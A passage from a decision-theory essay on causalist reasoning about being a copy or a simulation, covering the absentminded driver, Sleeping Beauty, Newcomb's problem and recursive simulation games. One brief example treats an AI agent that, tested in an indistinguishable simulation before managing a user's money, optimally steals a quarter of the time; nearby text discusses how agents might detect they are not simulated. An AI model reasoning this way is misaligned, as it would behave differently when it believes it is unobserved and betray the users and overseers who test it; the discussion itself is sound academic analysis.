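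A shared concern is more natural when the two positions belong to one person at different times. Suppose an experimenter wakes someone on Monday and again on Tuesday, erasing her memory in between, and on each day she plays the game against herself on the other day. The experimenter pays Monday's winnings into her bank account and cancels Tuesday's. On both days she wants the account to grow, and she doesn't know which day it is. Cooperating leaves the account 2 lower than defecting would if it is Monday, and 3 higher if it is Tuesday, so a self-interested causalist should cooperate. A short-lived simulation that cares about the person it simulates might reasonably have a similar concern.

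In these cases, however, the players are no longer in a prisoner's dilemma. If B cares only about A's payoff, then B has the same utilities as A, and cooperating is better for B by 3 whatever A does. The players share one aim, and their only difficulty is that neither knows which role she has.

A critic may go further and say that the argument is just concern for the copy, described differently. The arithmetic supports this. Cooperating changes the agent's own payoff by −2 and the other player's by +3, and the ½ in the first calculation is the average of the two. An agent who knew exactly who she was, but gave both payoffs equal weight, would average the same numbers.

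An agent who cares equally about both players will still cooperate after learning which one she is, but an agent who cares only about A will defect if she learns that she is A. The two preferences are therefore distinct, though they lead to the same acts while the agent doesn't know who she is. Causalists never denied that an agent with either preference should then cooperate. Their claim was about an agent who wants the best for herself, and the uncertainty gives her no new reason to cooperate.

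### Ratifiable policies and the absentminded driver

The argument has a more general form for agents who share an aim. This form comes from Piccione and Rubinstein's *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (1997), which is about a single decision maker with a poor memory.

Their main example is a driver who sits in a bar planning his trip home. The first exit from the highway leads to a dangerous area, worth 0. The second leads home, worth 4. If he passes both, he spends the night at a motel, worth 1. The exits look alike, and when he reaches one he won't remember whether he has already passed another, so he cannot plan to act differently at the two exits. Always exiting gives him 0 and always continuing gives him 1.

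He does better by tossing a weighted coin at each exit. If he leaves with probability x, his expected payoff is 4x(1 − x) + (1 − x)², which reaches its maximum of 4/3 at x = 1/3.

When he gets to an exit, he still has no reason to depart from this plan. If he follows it, he is certain to reach the first exit and has a 2/3 chance of reaching the second, so GT gives him credence 3/5 in being at the first and 2/5 in being at the second. Leaving now is worth 3/5 × 0 + 2/5 × 4 = 8/5. To evaluate continuing, he assumes that he will toss the same coin if he comes to another exit. Continuing from the first exit is then worth 1/3 × 4 + 2/3 × 1 = 2, and continuing from the second is worth 1. The expected value of continuing is therefore 3/5 × 2 + 2/5 × 1 = 8/5, the same as that of leaving.

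A policy with this property is called ratifiable. An agent who expects to follow it everywhere else finds no single change of act that looks better. Formally, a policy π is ratifiable if every act a to which it gives positive probability has the highest value of

Σ P(s | π) × E[u | do a at s, and follow π elsewhere]

where the sum is over the positions s at which the agent might be.

The driver's plan was also ex ante optimal, meaning it had the highest expected utility as judged before the problem began. Piccione and Rubinstein proved that, in problems of this kind, every ex ante optimal policy is ratifiable under CDT with generalised thirding.

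Their theorem assumes a single payoff function for all the positions, which is easy to accept for the driver because he is the same man at both exits. Piccione and Rubinstein also mention John Isbell's older interpretation, in which the decision maker is an organisation whose many agents have the same interests. A and B fit that interpretation if both care about A, but not if each cares about herself.

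### Checking the theorem on the copies

Suppose A and B both follow the policy of cooperating with probability p, each using her own randomising device. Their policies always match, and their acts are certain to match when p is 0 or 1. A's expected payoff is

3p² + 0 × p(1 − p) + 5(1 − p)p + 2(1 − p)² = 2 + p

This is highest when p is 1, so the ex ante optimal policy for agents who care about A is to cooperate for certain. By the earlier calculation, cooperating has an advantage of ½ whatever the other player does, so this policy is ratifiable, as the theorem requires. It is also the only ratifiable policy, because at any lower p the agent would prefer to cooperate.

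The same numbers show why the theorem holds. Suppose both players raise p by a tiny amount ε. The change at A's position lowers A's payoff by 2ε and the change at B's position raises it by 3ε, for a net gain of ε. Other games may also have terms in ε², because both players act differently at once, but these become negligible as ε shrinks. A causalist who uses GT adds up the same effects, one position at a time, and divides by the expected number of positions, which here gives 1/2. If some act looked better to her than those in her policy, shifting slightly towards it at every position would raise the expected payoff as seen from the start, so the policy could not have been optimal.

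This reasoning depends on GT specifically, as becomes clear when the number of copies varies. Suppose the machine makes a copy with probability 3/4, and that if it doesn't, A plays against a device that always defects. The agent cares about A. Evaluated from the start, a policy of cooperating gets A 1 more than defecting if there is a copy and 2 less if there isn't, so its expected advantage is 3/4 × 1 − 1/4 × 2 = 1/4. Under GT, her credence in being B is 3/7, just above the threshold of 2/5, so she cooperates, as she would have planned. Under halfing, it is 3/8, just below the threshold, so she defects.

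The theorem also needs the assumption that the other player's act stays fixed, which Piccione and Rubinstein acknowledge is an additional assumption. The opposite assumption is that the driver would do at any other exit whatever he decides to do at this one. Under the opposite assumption, and with the same beliefs about his position, the only stable plan is to leave with probability 5/9, which has an expected payoff of about 1.19 instead of 1.33. Piccione and Rubinstein found both assumptions appealing and neither universally valid. A causalist has a reason to prefer the first, since her act in one room doesn't influence the copy's act in the other.

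### Why causalists should be thirders

In 2010, R. A. Briggs used the Sleeping Beauty problem to give a reason for adopting GT that is independent of its making causalists cooperate. Without such a reason, a sceptic could fairly call GT contrived. In the problem, researchers put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. They wake her on Monday, and if the coin landed tails, they erase her memory of that waking and wake her again on Tuesday. Thirders think that on waking, her credence in heads should be 1/3, and halfers think it should be 1/2.

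Briggs's argument draws on a pair of bets that Christopher Hitchcock devised. On Sunday, Beauty can take a bet that wins $15 on tails and loses $15 on heads. At each waking, she can take one that wins $10 on heads and loses $10 on tails. Each bet carries a tiny bonus, so she takes it if she regards it as fair. A causalist who is a halfer accepts all of them, because at each waking she treats any bet on the other day as fixed and regards the current one as fair. Apart from the bonuses, she is sure to lose $5. On heads she loses $15 and wins $10, and on tails she wins $15 and loses $10 twice.

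A causalist who is a thirder turns down the bet at each waking because its expected value is 1/3 × $10 − 2/3 × $10, a loss of about $3.33. An evidentialist who is a halfer also turns it down. For her, accepting now is evidence that she accepts at every waking, so she expects to lose $20 on tails, and the expected value is 1/2 × $10 − 1/2 × $20, a loss of $5. But an evidentialist who is a thirder counts the second waking twice, once in her credence and once in the payoff, and a different pair of bets guarantees that she loses money. Briggs concluded that causalists should be thirders and evidentialists should be halfers.

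Conitzer (2015), in *A Dutch book against sleeping beauties who are evidential decision theorists*, disputed the second half of this pairing. He described a variant in which evidentialists are open to a sure loss whether they are halfers or thirders. His objection doesn't affect the causalist's half, so a causalist can adopt GT without having thought about prisoner's dilemmas. This answers the charge that the credences are contrived, but it doesn't help defend the preferences, because the gains and losses from all of Beauty's bets go to the same person.

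### When defecting is ratifiable as well

The theorem guarantees that the best policy is ratifiable, but worse policies can be ratifiable too. The AI researcher Jessica Taylor emphasised this in 2016, when she proved a version of the result for agents who act on what they currently observe and remember nothing earlier. In her version, every policy that is best overall is consistent with CDT and the self-indication assumption, but some policies consistent with both are not the best. She compared this to a game in which all the players want the same thing but can still get stuck in an equilibrium that is bad for everyone.

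The usual payoffs happen to rule this out for the copies, but others do not. Suppose that a lone defector gets 4, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 2 if both defect, and a lone cooperator gets −5. This is still a prisoner's dilemma when each player cares about herself. Suppose again that both copies care only about A, and that each has credence 1/2 that she is A.

If the agent expects cooperation from the other player:

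- As A, she gets A 3 by cooperating and 4 by defecting, so cooperating costs 1.
- As B, she gets A 3 by cooperating and −5 by defecting, so cooperating gains 8.

Cooperating has an expected advantage of 3.5, and always cooperating is ratifiable.

If she expects defection from the other player:

- As A, she gets A −5 by cooperating and 2 by defecting, so cooperating costs 7.
- As B, she gets A 4 by cooperating and 2 by defecting, so cooperating gains 2.

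Defecting now has an expected advantage of 2.5, so always defecting is ratifiable too. Two copies who expect to defect will each see that expectation as a good reason to defect, although both would prefer the outcome in which A gets 3.

A third ratifiable policy is to cooperate with probability 5/12. If both cooperate with probability p, cooperating looks better to the agent when p is above 5/12 and defecting looks better when it is below. At exactly 5/12 she is indifferent, so she has no reason to change. But A's expected payoff is 6p² − 5p + 2, which is lowest at 5/12, where it is about 0.96. The worst available policy is therefore ratifiable. It is unstable, though, because an agent who became slightly more confident of cooperation would move towards cooperating, and one slightly less confident would move towards defecting.

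Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer stated the exact condition in 2022. As Cooper and colleagues restate it, a policy is ratifiable under CDT with GT if and only if no slight shift towards any act would begin to raise the ex ante expected payoff. At p = 0 in this game, a slight shift towards cooperating lowers A's payoff, because its most likely effect is that one player cooperates alone, and half the time that player is A. A large shift by both players would raise A's payoff, but an agent who considers one act at a time never evaluates such a shift.

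*The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (2023) characterises the ratifiable policies as the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker points of the problem of maximising ex ante utility. These points pass the standard calculus test for a constrained maximum. Every true maximum passes this test, but so do some other points.

An agent could compare the policies directly and pick the best. This is easy with two acts but may be hard in large problems. According to *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (2026), it is NP-complete to tell whether some policy reaches a given value or all of them fall short by a fixed margin, so no known method is fast in every case. This is one reason researchers look for ratifiable policies instead. But the difficulty for a causalist is one of principle, because CDT's rule covers choosing an act, not choosing a policy for both players. If she expects both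 to defect, she should defect under that rule. To require cooperation, she needs a further principle for selecting among ratifiable policies, much as Spohn needed one for dependency equilibria.

The best policy may not be to always cooperate. Suppose the payoffs are as usual, except that a lone defector gets 10 instead of 5. If each copy cooperates with probability p, A's expected payoff is 2 + 6p − 5p², which peaks at 3.8 when p = 0.6. Always cooperating would give A only 3. It also isn't ratifiable, because if an agent expected the other player to cooperate, cooperating would lose A 7 if the agent were A and gain A only 3 if the agent were B. So the theorem supports whatever policy is best for the shared aim. In many prisoner's dilemmas that policy is mutual cooperation, but here the copies do better by leaving some chance that A will defect alone.

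### Twins whose shoes differ in colour

Everything so far has depended on neither person being able to tell which one she is. Suppose the machine now gives A red shoes and B blue ones, and both people know in advance that it will. Each looks down and knows which player she is. The colours don't otherwise affect how they think about the game.

If both care about A, the one in red shoes defects, because she now knows that cooperating would lower A's payoff by 2. The one in blue shoes cooperates, because she knows that this will raise A's payoff by 3. A gets 5 and B gets 0. This serves their shared aim better than mutual cooperation did, so they should welcome having different shoes, but the argument for mutual cooperation no longer applies. If each cares about herself, both defect, as they did when their shoes were the same.

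A woman who cares about A should defect even on fairly weak evidence that she is A. Suppose the machine gives A red shoes and B blue ones with probability r, and otherwise does the reverse. If she is wearing red shoes, her credence that she is B is 1 − r, which is below the threshold of 2/5 when r is above 3/5.

None of this affects the correlation between two self-interested twins. They reason the same way with the labels exchanged and reach the same conclusion, so each can still infer the other's choice from her own. An evidentialist therefore has as much reason to cooperate with a twin in blue shoes as with one in red. Conitzer relied on this sort of correlation in his argument about Beauty, where an act is evidence of what she would do with different but "symmetric" information. Cooper and colleagues likewise distinguish exact copies, who have all the same observations, from "decision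 theoretic copies", who only act the same in all relevant situations.

Suppose player A wears red shoes and her copy, B, wears blue ones, and both know this. Most people who think it foolish to defect against a copy would still think so here, because their reason is that the copy will do as they do. A causalist who cooperates only because she might be the other player has to treat this case differently from one in which she can't tell the players apart. She sees that her shoes are red and knows that B's are blue, and she would have to ignore this evidence to keep giving credence 1/2 to being B.

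## Being a simulation run by a predictor or by the other player

An agent's uncertainty about which copy she is gives her reason to cooperate only if both copies care about the same person's payoff. They usually don't if each keeps her own winnings. But a simulation that someone runs to predict the agent's choice has no winnings of its own, so if it cares about anyone's payoff, it probably cares about the agent's. Some causal decision theorists have used this to argue for taking one box in Newcomb's problem, and the argument also applies to some prisoner's dilemmas.

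### The argument in Newcomb's problem

In a November 2005 blog post, *Dude, it's like you read my mind*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson points out that an agent can base her choice on anything she likes. He imagines someone who lets her mind wander and takes one box because the words she has thought of contain an odd number of letters. To foresee this, a predictor must be able to follow her whole train of thought. Aaronson calls this task "you-complete", meaning that anyone who can do it can predict everything else about her too. He concludes that the predictor must be running a simulation so detailed that it is another copy of her. She therefore can't know whether she is the real participant or the simulation.

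In *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*, Neal (2006) gave much the same argument, which he had first written up twenty years earlier. He thought simulation was the only plausible way to predict people so accurately without backward causation. He relied on functionalism, the view that anything organised in the right way has a mind, whatever it is made of. In his 2026 paper, Neal finds it strange that Lewis described prediction by replica in 1979 without considering that the agent might be the replica.

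Suppose that the agent wants the real participant to get as much money as possible, whichever of the two she is. If she is real, taking one box loses $1,000. If she is the simulation, taking one box causes the predictor to put $1,000,000 in the real opaque box. Let s be her credence that she is the simulation. The expected advantage of taking one box is

1,000,000s − 1,000(1 − s) = 1,001,000s − 1,000

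which is positive when s is above 1/1001. When s is 1/2, the advantage is $499,500. She can hold the other one's choice fixed, as CDT requires, because neither the loss nor the gain depends on it.

The simulation argument relies only on ordinary causation, which runs forward in time. Spohn's argument requires a single decision to cause both the prediction and the act, but Cooper and colleagues point out that in the simulation argument the agent influences only one or the other.

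A causalist can also use the argument to answer the claim that she should take both boxes because a friend who could see into the opaque box would tell her to. A friend who knew that she was real would tell her to take both, but one who knew that she was the simulation would tell her to take only the opaque box. She doesn't know which she is, so she can't work out the advice in advance, and it no longer supports taking both.

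### A predictor who is right three times in four

If the predictor always runs exactly one simulation, a credence of 1/2 in being the simulation is the natural choice. The choice is harder when the predictor is less reliable. Cooper and colleagues describe a predictor that is right 75 per cent of the time and tosses a fair coin to choose its method. On heads, it fills the opaque box at random. On tails, it simulates the agent and fills the box if the simulation takes one box. Before the coin is tossed, a policy of one-boxing has an expected payoff of $750,000 and a policy of two-boxing $251,000.

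This has the structure of the Sleeping Beauty problem, because someone faces the boxes once after heads and twice after tails. Halfing and thirding give these credences:

| Position | Halfing | Thirding |
|---|---|---|
| Real, after heads | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Real, after tails | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Simulation, after tails | 1/4 | 1/3 |

Halfers argue that the agent knew she would face the boxes however the coin landed, so she learns nothing about the coin from facing them. Thirders answer that if the experiment were repeated many times, the coin would have landed heads on only a third of the occasions when someone faced the boxes.

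Neal's 2006 paper supports thirding with a betting argument, as Briggs later did, and with the general rule that one should ask how likely it is that someone with exactly one's own memories exists. Two wakings give any particular set of detailed memories two chances to occur, so having those memories favours tails. This works for Beauty if her two wakings differ in some small detail. But a perfect simulation would have the same memories as the real participant, so its existence would not make those memories more likely to occur. Neal's rule would then leave the probability of tails at 1/2, so it supports thirding here only if the simulation is slightly imperfect.

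With this predictor, the agent should take one box under either rule. The expected advantage is $249,250 under halfing and about $332,667 under thirding. The rules disagree only about predictors who are barely better than chance. Suppose that the predictor simulates the agent with probability m and otherwise fills the box at random. Judged in advance, a policy of one-boxing is better if m is above 1/1000. Once the agent faces the choice, she should take one box if her credence in being the simulation is above 1/1001. Under thirding that credence is m/(1 + m), so the threshold for m is also 1/1000. Under halfing it is m/2, so m has to be about twice as large.

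### Several simulations

A predictor who can't simulate people perfectly might run several simulations and go by the majority. Neal's 2026 paper analyses the case of three, where the agent has a credence of 3/4 that she is a simulation. Suppose that everyone involved takes one box with probability p, each randomising separately. A simulation's choice matters only if the other two are split, which has probability 2p(1 − p). The advantage of taking one box is therefore

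¾ × 2p(1 − p) × 1,000,000 − ¼ × 1,000

If all the others are certain to take one box, this is −$250, because no single simulation can change the majority. Neal finds that the best policy is to take one box with a probability of about 0.99983, which is worth eight cents more than always taking one box. This policy is also stable, because an agent who considered a slightly different probability would have reason to return to 0.99983.

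Always taking both boxes is also stable, although Neal doesn't discuss it. When p is 0, taking one box is again $250 worse than taking both, so a causalist who expects all her counterparts to take both should do the same, and the real participant gets $1,000. A high credence in being a simulation therefore justifies one-boxing only if she also thinks it likely enough that her own choice will decide the prediction.

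### When the other player runs the simulation

Suppose that the other player in a prisoner's dilemma simulates the agent once and then does whatever the simulation did. With the usual payoffs, cooperating lowers the agent's payoff by 2 if she is real. If she is the simulation, cooperating makes the other player cooperate, which raises the real agent's payoff by 3 whatever the real agent does. An agent who cares about the real one's payoff therefore has an expected advantage from cooperating of

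3s − 2(1 − s) = 5s − 2

This is positive when s is above 2/5. At s = 1/2 it is 1/2.

The choice between halfing and thirding matters more with these payoffs. Suppose the other player runs the simulation with probability c and otherwise acts independently. A thirder then cooperates when c is above 2/3, the same threshold she would have chosen in advance, while a halfer cooperates only when c is above 4/5.

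The other player's reason for copying the simulation is less clear. If she is a self-interested causalist, she will defect after seeing the simulation cooperate, because that gets her 5 instead of 3 if the real agent cooperates too. The argument works only if the other player is committed to copying or has some further reason to do it.

In an example from *Computing Game Symmetries and Equilibria That Respect Them* (2025), the person running the simulation does have such a reason. Before letting an AI agent manage some money, a user runs it once in a simulation that it can't tell from reality. If it steals in the simulation, the user never gives it control of the money, and its payoff is 0. Suppose investing honestly is worth 1 to the agent and stealing successfully is worth 3. If it steals with probability p, its expected payoff is (1 − p)(1 + 2p), which has a maximum of 9/8 at p = 1/4.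 The possibility of being in a simulation therefore deters most theft but not all.

### Players who simulate each other

If each player tries to simulate the other and copy the result, each simulation has to contain another, without end. Caspar Oesterheld proposed in 2019 that each program cooperate without simulating with some small probability, which eventually stops the regress. *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) studies a different arrangement, in which a device simulates both players together and shows them the result before they choose.

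A single simulation of this kind gives the real players no reason to cooperate. They have seen a simulation and the simulated players have not, so the real players know that they are real and defect whatever they saw.

Kovarik and colleagues therefore let the simulated players watch simulations too. At each level, the device runs a further simulation with probability p, and otherwise the players at that level must choose immediately. Players see everything that happened in the simulations below them, but can't tell whether they are in a simulation watched from above. Only the real players' acts determine the payoffs, and the simulated players care only about those payoffs.

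The deepest simulation finishes first, and its result passes up one level at a time. This resembles a repeated game in which only the last round counts and nobody knows which round is last. Kovarik and colleagues prove that any pair of strategies has the same expected payoffs in the simulation game as in an infinitely repeated game where each round counts p times as much as the one before.

Suppose both players cooperate unless they have seen a defection below them. However many simulations a player has seen, her credence that she is real is 1 − p. If she is real, defecting gains her 2. If she is simulated, the players above her will see the defection and defect too, so her real self will get 2 instead of 3. Cooperating is at least as good as defecting when p × 1 ≥ 2(1 − p), which means p is at least 2/3. When p is 0.99, the expected gain from defecting is 0.02 and the expected loss is 0.99.

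The required credence in being simulated is higher than the 2/5 needed against an opponent who copies, because defecting in a simulation now lowers the real self's payoff by only 1. The dispute between thirders and halfers mostly disappears, though, because in any run of the game each player chooses at most once after seeing a given number of simulations, which leaves no repeated occasions to count.

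Causalists who might be watched in a simulation have a good reason to cooperate, even if the players are not alike. Kovarik and colleagues contrast this reason with "superrationality", Douglas Hofstadter's name for cooperating because a similar opponent will choose the same way. Superrationality depends on a controversial view about non-causal links between choices, whereas being watched in a simulation gives a player an ordinary causal reason to cooperate.

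The device doesn't guarantee cooperation. Always defecting is still an equilibrium, and one player can use the same kind of threat to force the other into an unfair arrangement. A known limit on the number of simulations also removes the reason to cooperate. Players who have seen the maximum number know that they are real, so they defect, and cooperation then unravels down to the deepest simulation, as it does in a game repeated a fixed number of times.

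### A copy who only reasons alongside the agent

An exact copy in another room thinks about the same problem and then acts, without running any simulation. But her thinking would predict the agent's choice as well as any simulation could, so one might treat it as a simulation of the agent. The agent might then give a credence of 1/2 to being the copy.

The arithmetic would then be the same as for the two copies A and B when both care about A. Calling B a simulation does not change the arithmetic, but it makes the assumption about what B wants easier to overlook, because a simulation that ends as soon as it has chosen can gain nothing for itself. B, however, will leave the room with her own payoff, and if that is what she cares about, she should defect.

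Neal takes one box when the predictor uses simulation, but defects in the ordinary prisoner's dilemma. In his example, two embezzlers, Alice and Sue, have each authorised a payment of $1,000,000 to the other, and each can cancel the payment she authorised and take $1,000 for herself. Sue's choice may be a fair guide to Alice's, but it is just as good a guide to the choice of any other embezzler of her type, so Neal does not regard it as a prediction of Alice in particular. This reason for defecting doesn't apply to an exact copy, who matches the agent in every detail. But Neal's other reason, that neither player controls what the other does, still applies.

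### Predicting without simulating

The Newcomb argument also fails if the predictor uses a method other than simulation. Wolfgang, a commenter on Aaronson's post, objected that the predictor only has to predict which boxes someone will take, not all her inner feelings. Aaronson replied that she could make her choice depend on any of those feelings. This shows that a predictor who is never wrong about anyone must be able to follow such thoughts, but most people don't make their choice depend on them.

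Wolfgang also pointed out that if Aaronson's solution became famous, the predictor would only have to check whether the participant knew and accepted it. The predictor would then not need to simulate her, so she would lose her reason for taking one box.

Neal's 2026 paper describes a more ordinary predictor in a town settled by Norwegians and Italians. It might use church membership, library loans, bowling scores or what people eat in restaurants, and it is right 80 per cent of the time. It doesn't simulate anyone's reasoning about the boxes, so a participant has no reason to suspect that she is a simulation. Neal says she should take both boxes, and thinks that only nearly perfect prediction requires simulation.

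A causalist who doesn't know the predictor's method may still have reason to take one box. Under thirding, one-boxing is better whenever her credence that the predictor ran one simulation is above 1/1000. As with Spohn's graphs, the size of the prizes makes even an unlikely hypothesis important. In the prisoner's dilemma, the threshold is 2/3.

### Evidence of being real

The agent might notice something that a simulation would lack, but in *Can you control the past?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith explains why a good predictor has to prevent this. If the simulation could learn from a sign on the wall that it was a simulation, it could take one box and cause the predictor to add the million. The real participant, seeing a different sign, could then take both boxes and leave with $1,001,000, and the prediction would be wrong.

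Weak evidence of being real makes little difference in Newcomb's problem. An agent who starts with a credence of 1/2 that she is real should take both boxes only if her evidence is more than 1,000 times as likely if she is real as if she is a simulation. In the prisoner's dilemma with a copying opponent, a ratio above 1.5 is enough for her to defect.

Neal accepts that if simulations had no experiences, a conscious participant would know that she was real and should take both boxes. Kovarik and colleagues avoid this difficulty by considering computer programs, which receive information about the world as a stream of bits that a simulator can in principle reproduce. They think the stream is easy to reproduce for a program that reads a list of numbers and returns the size of a donation. But if the program had to pay from its owner's online bank account, the simulator would need a convincing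 replica of the bank.

### Whether a simulation has a stake in the money

The simulation can't spend money and will probably end as soon as it has chosen. Aaronson assumes that it wants to maximise the real person's earnings. Neal (2006) suggests that it might have sympathy for the real participant, or that the participant had always intended to give the money to a good cause. The second suggestion avoids the problem of indexical preferences, because a wish to support a charity refers to the same charity whoever has it.

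By 2026, Neal had come to doubt that a simulation could coherently be indifferent to the real participant. He argues that a person changes from minute to minute, so someone who cared only about "me" and not about people who closely resemble her would have no reason to care about her own future. But a person can care about her future self because she will become that self, whether or not she cares about people who resemble her. For example, she may save for her old age without caring about a stranger who shares all her opinions.

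Neal's claim would also prove too much when applied to the prisoner's dilemma. If close resemblance required concern, exact copies would have to care about each other, and if each cared about the other as much as about itself, they would no longer be in a prisoner's dilemma.

### Carlsmith's objections

Carlsmith discusses the whole strategy under the heading "Identity crises are no defense of CDT". He begins with a case where it works. Suppose that the simulation and the real participant both care only about the real one, and that the agent is 99 per cent confident that each will take one box. Her expected values are:

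| | One box | Both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| If she is the simulation | $1,000,010 | $10 |
| If she is real | $990,000 | $991,000 |
| Average | $995,005 | $495,505 |

One-boxing is better by $499,500, as before. Carlsmith adds that an agent who is confident she will one-box has no reason to change her mind, while one who is confident she will two-box does.

His first objection is that the strategy fails for an agent who cares only about herself. If she is the simulation, she gets nothing regardless of what she does. If she is real and is 99 per cent confident that both will take two boxes, one-boxing is worth $10,000 and two-boxing $11,000. If she thinks she is equally likely to be the simulation or real, these values fall to $5,000 and $5,500, so she still takes both boxes. As long as she might be real, she would do the same whatever she believed about who she was and what the other would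 do. One reply is that the simulation ought to care about the real participant, but Carlsmith says this is an objection to her preferences, not to two-boxing.

Carlsmith then argues that the strategy doesn't work for the twin prisoner's dilemma, where each player is selfish in this way. He also imagines twins who know which one they are because one wears blue and the other wears red. In another version, the authorities changed the copy's values when they made it, so one twin wants to create flourishing utopias and the other wants paperclips. Carlsmith thinks these twins should still cooperate if their choices are correlated strongly enough and cooperation benefits both enough. As with the twins in blue and red, uncertainty about identity can't explain why.

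Carlsmith also doubts that one-boxing is right only when the predictor uses a simulation that the agent might be. The predictor might instead use the agent's genes, or observations of many people like her. This objection is a problem only for someone who wants CDT to favour one-boxing against every reliable predictor, and not for a causalist who, like Neal, thinks two-boxing is correct in those cases.

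Finally, Carlsmith says he is convinced by imagining repeated trials rather than by the thought that he might be a simulation. He pictures practising with play money as often as he likes, trying every trick he can think of, and finding that the predictor is always right. By the time the money is real, he feels that one-boxing will get him a million and two-boxing a thousand. A causalist might reply that a predictor who foresaw every trick would probably be running a detailed simulation, so the practice rounds are evidence for Aaronson's premise. Carlsmith partly agrees, since he says the play-money argument is most persuasive when the prediction is very fine-grained.

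He concludes that Aaronson can't always take the million and keep his ordinary view of causation. His objection about selfish twins is the most damaging for a causal decision theorist who wants to cooperate with a copy, because each twin cares about her own payoff.

### Identifying with anything that functions as one does

Cooper and colleagues consider a reply to the objection that predictors need not run simulations: perhaps whether an agent identifies with something should depend only on how it behaves or functions. If she is sure that the prediction will match her act, she might treat the prediction as an exact copy of herself and give some credence to being it. They extend this idea to predictors and twins who match the agent imperfectly, using a "dependence function" that maps her probability of each act to theirs. Aaronson similarly defines "you" as anything that suffices to predict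 your behaviour.

This would extend the argument to genetic predictors, but it seems too weak a standard for what the agent might be. A laboratory report with "one box" printed on it may give the same answer as the agent, but she can see two boxes and is weighing reasons, so she has ample evidence that she is not the report. A stricter standard would require the other thing to go through the same reasoning as she does. An exact copy and a detailed simulation both meet that standard, but a genetic test does not.

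The case is harder if the twins wear different hats. They may still reason in the same way about everything that matters to the choice, so each could count as an instance of the other by a functional standard. But this doesn't explain why a causalist should ignore the colour of her own hat, which tells her which twin she is.

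## How far beliefs about being a copy can be generalised

An agent who might be an exact copy or a simulation can have an ordinary causal reason to cooperate, if she cares about the right person's payoff. But many twins think only roughly as she does, and many predictors guess her choice without simulating her. Cooper and colleagues ask whether a causal decision theorist in these cases could still have beliefs about who she is that support the ex ante optimal policy, the policy that is best when judged in advance. They find that she usually can, although some of these beliefs are strange.

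### Dependence functions

Suppose that the agent cooperates with probability p. A dependence function F gives the probability, F(p), that some other person or thing cooperates. Cooper and colleagues call that person or thing a dependant. Some simple examples are:

- An exact copy has F(p) = p.
- A stranger whose choice has nothing to do with the agent's has a constant F, such as 0.3.
- A contrary twin, who always does the opposite, has F(p) = 1 − p.
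- In Newcomb's problem, a predictor who is right 75 per cent of the time fills the opaque box with probability 1/4 + p/2, where p is the probability that the agent takes one box.

F describes how the agent's expectations about the dependant vary with her own policy, whatever the reason for the connection. The ex ante optimal policy is therefore the one an evidentialist would plan. A causalist who planned ahead might choose differently. For example, if the predictor examined her genes at birth, nothing she decided as an adult could affect the prediction, so she would still plan to take both boxes. Cooper and colleagues are trying to make a causalist's acts match the plan an evidentialist would make.

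They also leave out what each dependant can see, so an agent may give some credence to being a twin whose shoes are a different colour from hers.

### Dorothea and Theodora

The main example is a prisoner's dilemma between identical twins, Dorothea and Theodora, whom the police have caught robbing a bank. Theodora takes a drug that stops her from forming memories, and she wakes twice to make her decision. If she defects on either occasion, she counts as having defected.

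The payoffs are the usual ones, so defecting gains Dorothea 2 and Theodora's cooperation gains her 3. If Dorothea cooperates with probability p, and Theodora cooperates with probability F(p) each time she wakes, Dorothea's ex ante payoff is

2(1 − p) + 3F(p)²

In the first version of the story, Theodora is the more indecisive twin:

F(p) = 1/6 + 2p² − (4/3)p³

She cooperates with probability 1/6 if Dorothea is certain to defect, 1/2 if Dorothea is equally likely to cooperate or defect, and 5/6 if Dorothea is certain to cooperate.

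This is how Theodora would behave if she ran three simulations of Dorothea at each waking, made the majority's choice with probability 5/6, and otherwise did the opposite. The probability that at least two of the three simulations cooperate is 3p² − 2p³, so Theodora cooperates with probability 1/6 + (2/3)(3p² − 2p³), which equals F(p).

The story doesn't mention simulations, but Dorothea can reason as if Theodora ran them. There would be six over the two wakings, plus Dorothea herself, so generalised thirding gives her a credence of 6/7 that she is a simulation. She can then compare her options as a causalist:

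- If she is really Dorothea, cooperating costs her 2.
- If she is a simulation, her act matters only when the other two simulations at that waking are split, which has probability 2p(1 − p). Cooperating then makes Theodora 2/3 more likely to cooperate at that waking. This is worth 3 to Dorothea if Theodora also cooperates at the other waking, which has probability F(p). The expected gain is 4p(1 − p)F(p).

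Overall, the advantage of cooperating is

(6/7) × 4p(1 − p)F(p) − (1/7) × 2

A mixed policy is ratifiable when this is zero. The table compares the three ratifiable policies with always cooperating.

| Probability of cooperating | Ex ante payoff | Ratifiable? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.08 | Yes |
| about 0.36 | 1.68 | Yes |
| about 0.88 | 2.19 | Yes |
| 1 | 2.08 | No |

Both the best policy, cooperating about 88 per cent of the time, and the worst, cooperating about 36 per cent, are ratifiable. Always defecting is ratifiable too, so if Dorothea expects to defect, these beliefs give her no reason to change. Always cooperating yields exactly as much as always defecting but isn't ratifiable, because if two of the three simulations are certain to cooperate, the third can't change the majority.

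The 6/7 figure depends on how Dorothea models Theodora. As Cooper and colleagues point out, one can always add a simulation that has no effect. If Theodora ran four simulations at each waking and ignored one, Dorothea's credence in being a simulation would be 8/9. Theodora could also run three simulations with probability 2/3 and follow the majority, and otherwise toss a fair coin. F would be the same, but the expected number of simulations would fall to four and the credence to 4/5.

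The ratifiable policies are the same in every case. When Dorothea is more confident that she is a simulation, each simulation has proportionately less influence. This makes it hard to regard 6/7 as her actual degree of belief that she is a simulation, since nothing in her situation favours it over 4/5 or 8/9.

### When no number of simulations is enough

Only some dependence functions can come from a fixed number of simulations. If Theodora runs N simulations, the probability of each pattern of acts is a product of p's and (1 − p)'s. There must therefore be a way to write her probability of cooperating as a polynomial in p and 1 − p with no negative coefficients, and the same holds for her probability of defecting.

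The function F(p) = 4p(1 − p) fails this test. It makes Theodora certain to defect when p is 0, so she must defect whenever all the simulations defect. But it also makes her certain to cooperate when p is 1/2, even though all the simulations might still defect.

The second version of the story fails it too. Dorothea now takes a drug that has a 0.2 chance of confusing her and making her choose at random. If she would otherwise cooperate with probability p, she actually cooperates with probability 0.8p + 0.1. Theodora has the same overall probability of cooperating at both wakings, so her probability at each one is

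F(p) = √(0.8p + 0.1)

Dorothea's ex ante payoff is 2.1 + 0.8p, and her best policy is to choose cooperation for certain. But a square root is not a polynomial, so no fixed number of simulations would reproduce F exactly.

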